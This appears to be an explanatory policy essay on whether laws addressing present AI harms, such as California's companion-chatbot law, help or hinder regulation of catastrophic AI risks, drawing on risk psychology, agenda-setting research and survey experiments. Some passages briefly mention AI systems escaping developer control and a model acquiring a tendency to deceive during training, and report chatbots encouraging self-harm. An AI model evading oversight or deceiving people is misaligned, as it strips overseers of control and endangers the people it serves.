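# Does regulating present AI harms help or hinder the regulation of catastrophic AI risks?

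## What would it mean for present AI harms to crowd out catastrophic risks?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) deal with two kinds of danger. AI systems already in use harm particular people, for example when a biased program rejects a job applicant or someone pastes a classmate's face into a pornographic video. More advanced systems might do damage on a very large scale, for instance by helping a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Most AI laws so far respond to harms that have already happened. Since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, scholars and policy analysts have argued about whether those laws help or hinder regulation of the larger dangers. Some fear that they use up political attention and tie the law to older products. Others expect them to build the agencies, alliances and legal tools that rules on larger dangers will need.

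### Present harms and catastrophic risks

A present harm is damage to identifiable victims from AI systems already in use. Biased hiring is a standard example. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) describes how a program that learns from a company's past hiring can, like Amazon's hiring algorithm, mark women down because the company used to hire mostly men. Another example is a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to self-harm.

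A catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large-scale damage from advanced AI. One example is AI helping people make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons. Another example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

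California's law SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A bad train crash can injure 50 people, so the definition covers far more than the human extinction scenarios that dominate some of the public debate.

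### The systems and the rules

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The term comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little supervision.

Lawmakers mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models count as frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two best-known thresholds, 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order on AI and 10^25 in the EU AI Act. SB 53 also uses 10^26.

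A use-based rule applies because of what someone does with an AI system. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that did not become law in that form. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system made decisions that materially affected a person's access to things like jobs, banking or insurance. A model-based rule applies because of the model's properties, whatever its use. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations plan for harms such as mass casualties. A model-based rule aimed at catastrophic risks, like SB 1047, is a frontier rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a third design, which applies because of the company's properties, such as whether it spends more than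 $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Regulators usually address present harms with rules on how AI is used. These rules fit catastrophic risks badly because the danger can arise before a model has any users. During training, a model might develop a tendency to deceive people. Once it is on the market, its users can do little to detect the tendency and may be the people it threatens.

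Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, affects the whole debate in the United States because the states have written many of the country's AI rules.

### Four claims and their counterparts

Crowding out occurs when action on present harms leads to less action on catastrophic risks than would otherwise have happened. The opposite is the groundwork effect, in which action on present harms makes later action on catastrophic risks easier or better. People who worry about crowding out often treat four separate claims as one. These claims are about public attention, legislators' time, legal definitions and political goodwill.

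Voters and journalists can follow only so many stories about AI, and a story about a victim is easier to follow than a probability. If most of what people hear concerns deepfakes and chatbots, they may conclude that AI regulation is meant only for problems like these. One reply is that attention to present harms lays the groundwork for regulating catastrophic risks, because the hard part is getting AI onto the political agenda at all. Tokson and colleagues expect a political culture that recognises AI risk in one area to be more open to recognising it in another. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners should talk about concrete harms to mobilise the public. It reasons that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions settle the outcome, and that in the United States, with a powerful technology lobby and a sympathetic administration, the outcome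 is likely to favour faster AI development. This strategy assumes that a public roused by deepfakes will go on to support rules about biological weapons.

A legislative session has a fixed number of days, and a committee has a handful of aides, few of whom know much about machine learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that even unlimited money would not soon fix this shortage of time and technical competence. They use the point to argue for frontier rules that cover only a few large developers. The shortage seems to be a bigger problem for broad use-based rules. They argue that HB 1709, as worded, might have required an employer who advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Officials who enforce such duties have less time for anything else. On the groundwork view, however, the same work trains those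 officials. Once a first AI law exists, lawmakers can amend it to meet a new threat instead of starting from nothing, and some of the tools carry over. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can reveal both toxic output and how much dangerous information the model contains.

Of the four claims, the one about definitions may concern the most lasting effects, because statutes outlast news cycles. If drafters define a law's scope with a résumé-screening program in mind, they may write duties that make sense for a single decision at a single moment but suit an AI agent poorly. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that any rule about the best way to use a technology writes present assumptions into law. They worry that such rules may outlaw useful inventions, but the same mechanism could also leave new dangers outside the law. Kolt, a legal scholar writing in the *Washington University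 Law Review* while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, found such a gap in the American and European proposals of the time, which largely failed to deal with general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

Rules for frontier AI also become outdated. In the same month as the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that gained much of its ability from using extra computation when answering questions. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news." Outdated definitions therefore count against present-harm laws only where those laws are harder to correct than the alternatives, or where they take the place of a better definition that would otherwise have been adopted.

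The opposing argument is that early laws lay groundwork, because legislators learn to define AI by trying. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without some way to tell which products belong to it. A narrow law gives courts and agencies early practice with that problem. The practice can lead to better definitions only if someone revises the old ones. Under SB 53, a state department must advise the legislature every year from January 2027 on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature still has to find time to make them.

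Political goodwill is the willingness of legislators, companies and voters to accept another AI law. A company that has spent a year on compliance paperwork for its hiring software will probably oppose the next AI bill, whatever its subject. This opposition is more serious in the United States, because Congress could preempt burdensome state hiring rules with a law broad enough to remove state rules on frontier AI as well. But a law that protects people without burdening companies too much can make the next one less alarming, and a campaign that wins once keeps its members and contacts. Tokson and colleagues add that catastrophic risks can also build support for regulating present harms, because the prospect of catastrophe may persuade people who are unmoved by discrimination and privacy concerns.

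Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. A legislature might pass a deepfake law in an afternoon, with no opposition and hardly any staff time, but write a definition into it that causes problems for a decade. An opinion poll provides evidence about attention and perhaps goodwill, but not about definitions.

### Why several years of gradual progress matter most

If AI went from its present abilities to vastly greater ones in a few months, legislatures would pass very few laws in that time, and the side effects of those laws on later ones would hardly matter. If the same advance takes several years, harms arrive in small steps: biased screening programs, then chatbots that encourage self-harm, then agents that do damage while carrying out a task. Each step leads to victims, hearings, and then a bill written with the harmful system in mind, which developers may have replaced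 before the law takes effect.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. If AI advances gradually, legislators face this choice repeatedly while their earlier laws remain in force. Ill-fitting laws have more time to accumulate, but officials also have more time to gain experience and amend them. Gradual progress therefore increases both effects, but that alone does not show which is larger.

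### What would count as evidence

Crowding out is a claim about what would have happened without present-harm laws, so a list of existing laws cannot establish it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (March 2025) criticizes existing rules for dealing piecemeal with matters such as privacy, consumer safety and discrimination, and for not treating AI as a threat to human existence. This was a largely fair description of the law at the time. But the law could have looked the same whether present-harm laws had displaced catastrophic-risk laws, were in the early stages of laying the groundwork for them, or had made no difference because no legislature was ready to pass one. Six months later California enacted SB 53, a catastrophic-risk law. That does not refute crowding out, since without the other laws California might have acted sooner or gone further.

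Kolt reports that well-documented harms have received significant resources and large-scale societal harms far fewer. Crowding out could explain this gap, but so could the tendency, which Kolt also notes, of people, including lawmakers, to systematically overlook rare and extreme events. If this tendency is the main cause, repealing deepfake laws would free up attention, but that attention would go to something other than catastrophic AI risk.

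Some critics make the reverse complaint, that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers that attention to one topic does not always reduce attention to another, and cites evidence that concern about present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. This counts against the simple claim that such talk reduced concern about present harms, but leaves open whether that concern would have grown faster without it.

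Better evidence requires a comparison. Researchers can randomly assign people to read about one kind of risk and then measure their concern about the other. They can also follow a single bill and look for signs that its sponsors dropped a frontier provision to save a clause on present harms, or borrowed wording and staff from an earlier law. Comparing states is harder because a state that is keen to regulate technology will tend to pass both kinds of law, even if neither helped the other.

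Any such comparison also has to sort laws and incidents into present harms and catastrophic risks, and the line between the two can move substantially in a few years, as it has for cyberattacks. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) forecast that automated hacking was likely to appear soon without adequate defences. In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) still found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated attacks in a way that would favour attackers over defenders. In January 2025, the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that attackers were beginning to use such systems and that the risk was growing but limited.

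By August 2026 American security agencies were warning about hackers who used AI-generated scripts to probe the industrial controllers that run pumps in water and energy plants. "This is not a theoretical risk," their advisory said, according to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. On 5 December 2026 came the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice about largely automated campaigns that had struck organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the wording that a Trump administration order prescribes for AI, as Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains.)

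An AI-run hack that steals one agency's files is a present harm. The same technique, used against a whole region's power supply, could meet California's definition of a catastrophe. A law against automated hacking therefore fits partly in both categories. If a researcher classified such a law under catastrophic risk in 2018 and under present harm in 2026, the data would show a shift in lawmakers' priorities when only the researcher's label had changed.

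## Why do visible incidents shape law more than larger risks that have not yet struck?

Legislators mostly respond to risks that they and their voters have heard about, and rarely rank risks by multiplying probability by damage. People hear far more about things that have happened than about things that might. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this pattern since the 1970s, mostly in areas such as pollution, crime and nuclear power. Their work provides much of the theoretical support for the fear of crowding out, though some of it favours the groundwork effect.

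### Judging a risk by what comes to mind

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose first for most of them. The median estimate for each consonant was that it appears first twice as often as third. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, such as "ask", so people wrongly assumed they were more common.

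Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easy to recall. It fails when an example is memorable for another reason, such as drama.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people can recall no precedent for an event, they try to imagine how it could happen, and consider it very unlikely if they can't think of a plausible story. Tversky and Kahneman did not test this part of the theory themselves, but they cite a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people managing land on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. If legislators think the same way, they will write AI laws to fit the worst incident so far.

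The availability heuristic can also make people overestimate catastrophic risks. Tversky and Kahneman remark that a film about an accidental nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely for a while, and there are many films about murderous machines. The heuristic therefore more plausibly predicts that people will neglect AI catastrophes that are hard to picture, such as one in which a model corrects a novice's mistakes in growing a pathogen, than that they will ignore all AI catastrophes.

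### What ten quiet years reveal

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a smaller harm happens once a week. The chance of ten years passing without the disaster is 0.99^10, or about 90%. A legislator who reads only the record of those ten years will therefore most likely find 520 cases of the smaller harm and none of the disaster, and will infer that the smaller harm is the whole problem.

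Whether this is a serious mistake depends on the size of the disaster. If the weekly harm kills one person each time, it kills 52 people a year. A disaster with a 1% yearly chance would have to kill 5,200 people to match that on average. The legislator would therefore be right to deal with the weekly harm before a disaster near SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. But a disaster with the same 1% chance that kills 100,000 people averages 1,000 deaths a year, about 19 times the toll of the weekly harm, and is just as likely as the smaller disaster not to have happened yet.

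A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety. Someone who starts out thinking that a 1% yearly risk and no risk at all are equally likely should still give the 1% risk a probability of about 47% after ten years without a catastrophe. Even if the yearly risk were 26%, ten years would pass without a catastrophe about one time in twenty. These calculations also assume that the risk stays constant, but AI systems will be much more capable in the tenth year than in the first.

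If the disaster does strike, the legislator will overestimate the risk instead, because one event in ten years looks like a risk of 10% a year, ten times the true figure. A legislator who relies only on the record will therefore regulate too little in most decades and may panic in the rest.

### How alarm spreads

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how private misjudgements of risk, which don't produce a statute by themselves, can build into public pressure for one. A striking event leads some people to voice a fear. Others who know little about the danger adopt the fear because their neighbours seem to share it, and some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid looking stupid or callous. Each statement of alarm makes the danger easier to call to mind, and therefore more believable to the next person who hears about it.

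Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. In the late 1970s, residents' fears grew into national alarm about buried waste, which Kuran and Sunstein regard as out of proportion to the evidence. Campaigners can start such a cascade deliberately. In a common sequence, an interest group gives information to members of Congress, who hold hearings at which the group testifies. Journalists report the testimony, citizens write to and phone Congress, and eventually Congress passes a law.

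The process can magnify small differences. Kuran and Sunstein point out that governments may tightly regulate one risk while people accept another, which experts consider equally serious, as "part of normal life." The legal response to chatbot harms could therefore outgrow the response to catastrophic risks by much more than the evidence warrants. The theory doesn't predict which danger will set off a cascade, but it does require a receptive public. Parents who already worry about social media are probably receptive to warnings about chatbots.

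Kuran and Sunstein mainly fear wasteful rules against minor risks. But they also think such campaigns can do a lot of good by breaking public apathy about a neglected problem, so a cascade can form around a real danger.

### Why attention runs out

Public alarm usually fades before anyone has solved the problem. The economist Anthony Downs described the typical course in a 1972 essay, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. At first only experts and interest groups worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people expect a quick solution. They gradually realise what a solution would require, some of them lose heart or get bored, and a newer problem takes over. Downs thought this happens mainly to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many other people, and are not exciting in themselves. Chatbot harms fit the first two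 conditions well, since few users come to serious harm and many enjoy the product. On this theory, the present interest in chatbot laws will not last. A catastrophic risk that has never struck may stay in the first stage, where only experts and interest groups worry.

Downs added that agencies and programmes created at the height of an alarm nearly always outlive it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up in the 1960s for the US government's War on Poverty. Congress replaced the office a few years after Downs wrote, but Head Start, a preschool programme that began there, still exists. A later test of the theory, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), found that governments do most of their organisational work when public concern is greatest or just afterwards. They therefore have little time to build something permanent, and the incident that caused the alarm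 will influence what they build. An AI incident could leave a country with only an office for chatbot complaints, but it could also leave trained staff who are still there when a different AI danger appears.

Governments, too, have limited attention. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, divide policymaking into two levels. Specialised committees, agencies and lobbyists handle thousands of issues at once, mostly by making small adjustments. Only a few issues at a time reach the full Congress and the president, where large changes tend to happen. In the late 1960s, for example, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together and reinforced one another. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, before the issue went back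 to the specialists.

More information doesn't remove this limit. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that American policymakers already receive far more information than they can use, so they ignore some of it and overreact to the rest. If so, another expert report on catastrophic AI risk will change little until something else moves the subject up the agenda.

The most direct theoretical argument for crowding out is that attention to even one issue leaves others unaddressed, as the political scientist Jonathan Lewallen writes in Policy & Politics (2026). But the argument depends on what legislators count as one issue. If they treat AI as a single subject, a hearing about chatbots may create an opening for a bill on frontier models. If they treat chatbots as a child safety issue, the same hearing may not help that bill and may take up the time it needed.

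Political scientists call a sudden, harmful incident that pushes a subject up the agenda a focusing event. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares several kinds, and their effects differ a good deal. According to the book's description at Woodslane, the visible damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised. An AI agent that escaped its developer's control but did no visible damage would resemble Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez, so it might change few votes even if it were an excellent warning.

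### From two deaths to the first chatbot laws

The first American laws on companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing, human-like personal conversation, allow a closer look at these mechanisms. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a companion chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker. She alleged that the company had used addictive design to draw him in and that the chatbot had encouraged him just before his death, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

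In January 2025 Padilla and fellow California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. Garcia appeared with Padilla at a press conference and testified at several hearings. In April Adam Raine, a California teenager, also died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and Padilla then wrote to every member of the legislature about the case. The bill gained momentum after Raine's death, according to *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots* (Bellan, 2025). It passed the Assembly 59–1 on 10 September and the Senate 33–3 the next day. Garcia and Raine's father testified before a US Senate subcommittee the following week, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October.

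This is close to the sequence of hearings and publicity that Kuran and Sunstein described in 1999, with lawsuits added. The lawsuits mattered because the parents' complaints quoted the chatbot conversations, which gave legislators a kind of evidence that no forecast of a future catastrophe can supply.

Repetition may also have made the claims more definite. In 2025 Padilla's office wrote that ChatGPT had "allegedly" encouraged Raine. In 2026 the office's *A Victory for Children* stated without qualification that he had died "after coaching by ChatGPT." A cascade would produce this change, but so would stronger evidence emerging between the two statements.

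Even at its height, the alarm did not turn every bill into law. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on minors' access to companion chatbots. F3 Law's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* (2025) reports that he vetoed it because its broad restrictions might unintentionally keep minors from using such products at all. His veto resembles the stage Downs describes in which people begin to see the drawbacks of a solution.

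New York passed its law on AI companions in the spring of 2025, as part of the state budget and before Raine's parents had sued. Padilla's office called California's law the first in the nation, but Wilson Sonsini's *New York Passes Novel Law Requiring Safeguards for AI Companions* says New York's was first. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* cites the growing use of AI companions and expert warnings about minors as the background. When the law took effect on 5 November, the state's attorney general did mention people whom AI had prompted to harm themselves (Hoodline, 2025). New York apparently didn't need a campaign around one family, perhaps because a provision inside a budget doesn't have to win its own vote. The incidents still influenced the law's contents, since the first duty it imposes is to detect and respond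 to signs of suicidal thoughts.

In California, the chatbot bill did not simply take the place of a law on larger risks. On 13 October, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) listed SB 243, the chatbot bill, together with SB 53, the state's catastrophic-risk law, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. The legislature passed both in one session, and no catastrophe had prompted SB 53. Nothing in the sequence of events suggests that legislators traded one for the other.

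The chatbot law also laid the groundwork for more law, though so far only on chatbots. Padilla had predicted that it would become "the bedrock for further regulation." The following year the legislature passed Adam's Law, a bill that builds on it, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Among other things, the bill calls for independent audits and for risk assessments before a companion chatbot is released.

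### The case for learning from victims

The history of American drug regulation suggests that laws prompted by incidents are not always a failure of foresight. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing whether it was toxic. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. No law had required a safety test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had labeled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it contained none.

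After diethylene glycol in a medicine killed patients, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold any new drug. This went much further than a ban on diethylene glycol in medicines would have. Reformers had been seeking a stronger law since 1933, so a broad bill was ready when the deaths created the will to pass it.

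The 1938 act later protected Americans from a danger its drafters did not have in mind. In 1960 a company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, found the safety data inadequate and repeatedly used the agency's powers under the act to delay the application. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

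Once again, the harm done by one product helped to change American law for all drugs. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, at first mainly over prices, and his reform bill was in trouble. After the news about thalidomide, Congress passed the 1962 amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, although thalidomide's effectiveness as a sedative had never been the issue.

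These are the strongest cases for the groundwork effect outside AI. Victims provide evidence of what went wrong and make it hard for politicians to vote against reform. But in both cases, reformers had a broader bill under way before the scandal broke. SB 243 was also before the legislature when Raine died, but it dealt only with companion chatbots. If people who worry about catastrophic risks want a visible incident to lead to a broader law, they probably need to have written that law beforehand.

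Waiting for victims before passing a law is tolerable only when society can bear the first disaster. The sulfanilamide deaths were terrible, but they led to a rule that has protected hundreds of millions of people since. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition, and it could lead to a protective law in the same way. But no later statute would make up for an engineered pandemic that killed millions. Loss of control might be even worse, because people might no longer be able to pass a law. In the example of the 1% yearly risk, a legislature that waits for a first case has about a one in ten chance of seeing the full disaster within a decade.

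Smaller incidents could warn of a disaster if they come first and resemble it closely enough. We can learn a lot about how companies test their products from a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot, but very little about pathogens. Kuran and Sunstein propose another remedy, which is to protect civil servants better from public pressure and have Congress oversee risks more systematically. They designed this to stop overreaction, but they also want policymakers to act on serious problems that the public overlooks. Officials whose job is to compare risks could put a danger that has no victims yet on the agenda, but a legislature would first have to find time to give them that job.

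## Does worry about one kind of AI risk reduce worry about the other?

If people can only worry about so much, more worry about deepfakes should leave less for engineered pandemics. Researchers have tested this idea on AI, though mostly in the opposite direction, because they wanted to check the complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms. Their results are still relevant to whether one worry displaces another, as is a larger body of research on whether recessions, pandemics and wars make people worry less about climate change.

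### The Zurich experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

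Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the May and June surveys, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

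The extinction headlines made people modestly more worried about extinction. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. On a ten-point version of the question in June, ratings rose by 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

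The same headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. AI's perceived capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points out of five in February and 0.12 in June, though only the February rise remained statistically significant after the correction. One result favours the distraction hypothesis. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected P value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In June, their rating was an estimated 0.11 points higher, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points. A fall as large as May's therefore looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

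Participants in June thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, since extinction would be far worse than any amount of biased hiring. Participants may have been expressing a general feeling that both are serious more than comparing the damage.

### The direction that matters for crowding out

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* says the experiments were meant to test whether warnings of a distant catastrophe make people less alert to present problems. Crowding out is the reverse effect, in which attention to present harms makes people less worried about catastrophe. The design could have tested that too, because one group read only about present harms and then rated existential risks. The article plots that group's average ratings beside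 the others for the June survey, but it reports regression estimates only for the extinction headlines, so its conclusion can't be assumed to hold in reverse. Hoes and Gilardi have put their data and code in a public archive, and estimating the effect of reading about present harms would take little work.

There is a common-sense case that the result would be similar. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning about a new danger of something does not usually make its other dangers seem less scary. This would apply in both directions. But people have heard about bias and job losses for longer than they have heard about extinction, so their opinions about extinction may be less settled and could move either way.

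Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak imitation of months of news coverage. Participants rated each risk on its own scale, so they could rate every risk highly. The surveys did ask people to rank the risks, and the May survey asked about support for AI policies, which is closer to what a legislator has to decide. However, the article concentrates on the separate ratings.

Worry may not lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists several reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people: they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see nothing in the scenario that relates to their own lives.

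### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics who say that existential risk is a distraction seldom explain how the distraction works. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest account. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only some of the possible dangers, and funders have to choose between them. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to settle on a few subjects. Rules written for superintelligence may then suit other problems badly. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might help contain a rogue system but make it harder to keep AI transparent and prevent monopolies.

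Richards and colleagues say that crowding out happens in one direction only. Giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but "the converse is not true." Their account of limited attention doesn't support this asymmetry. If a parliament has time for thirty laws a year, a deepfake law takes one of those places just as a frontier AI law does. The asymmetry must rest on two other claims in the essay, that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely and that work on present problems such as manipulation will also help to prevent it. The second claim is a version of the groundwork effect. Readers who reject both claims still have a good argument for crowding out, but it applies in both directions.

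*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs several such critics' distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI in their bills. The second is that these effects, if they exist, distract from present harms.

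The paper finds little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but there is no evidence that fear of extinction caused the boom, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Technology executives are prominent in the debate, but executives are prominent in most debates about their own industries, and those in tobacco and energy typically played the risks down. The paper also points out that AI companies react quickly to present embarrassments, which counts against the idea that they steer discussion towards the future. When the company's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and the feature was taken offline.

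The paper's evidence about politicians is dated. It relies on Governor Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. But in 2025 he signed both SB 53 and the companion chatbot law, so the effect that critics feared has appeared in California without any obvious distraction. This is a problem for the second premise.

That premise assumes that attention to one risk takes attention away from the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that this can happen to some extent. For instance, removing biased and toxic material from training data might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but nearly useless against existential risk. The critics lack evidence that the trade-off is large. People who fear that one concern will crowd out the other need the same kind of evidence, and the fact that time is limited isn't enough.

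### What happened after the alarm of 2023

The spring of 2023 offers a rough test. Interest in existential risk jumped after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement in May that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If the total amount of attention to AI were fixed, present harms should have received less of it.

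Most available indicators show no such loss. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose. Several well-known critics of AI companies gained followers on Twitter faster than before. In August the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the most capable models, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy.

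None of this is strong evidence. ChatGPT had made people curious about AI in general, so searches about bias could have risen even if the extinction debate reduced them. After a statistical adjustment for general interest in AI, most of the relationships are indistinguishable from zero. In the exceptions, more interest in existential risk went with fewer searches for copyright and more for the Algorithmic Justice League. But copyright covers far more than AI, and the adjustment can't remove every other influence. The critics may have gained some of their new followers by arguing about extinction. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so the money awarded in August may reflect priorities from before the spring.

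The main evidence of displacement comes from the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international processes were better suited to dealing with present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds this unremarkable, since climate summits also spend little time on air pollution. That may well be right. But searches, followers and grants can grow for both kinds of risk at once, whereas a summit has a fixed number of sessions, and existential risk took up more of them than present harms did.

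All these indicators again concern the effect of attention to existential risk on attention to present harms. Researchers could run a comparable test for crowding out in the other direction by checking whether searches, grants and hearings on catastrophic risks fell below their earlier trend after the 2025 publicity about chatbots and teenage suicide.

### Worry and attention in other crises

Psychologists call the idea that one worry displaces another the "finite pool of worry". Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The idea seemed to fit the recession that began in 2008, when more people came to doubt that climate change was real or serious.

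The hypothesis mostly failed a harder test during COVID-19. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, which asked how serious it was for themselves and their families, the average fell by only 0.10 points out of five. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

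Public discussion changed much more. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half after the pandemic began. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) counted the links Americans shared on Facebook. The median daily proportion about climate change fell from 0.25% to 0.05%, then recovered temporarily that autumn during severe wildfires. Spisak and colleagues trust such counts more than surveys, because people may tell an interviewer they care about the climate when they hardly engage with it.

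In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues measured worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change, but their worry about climate change did not fall. The researchers conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

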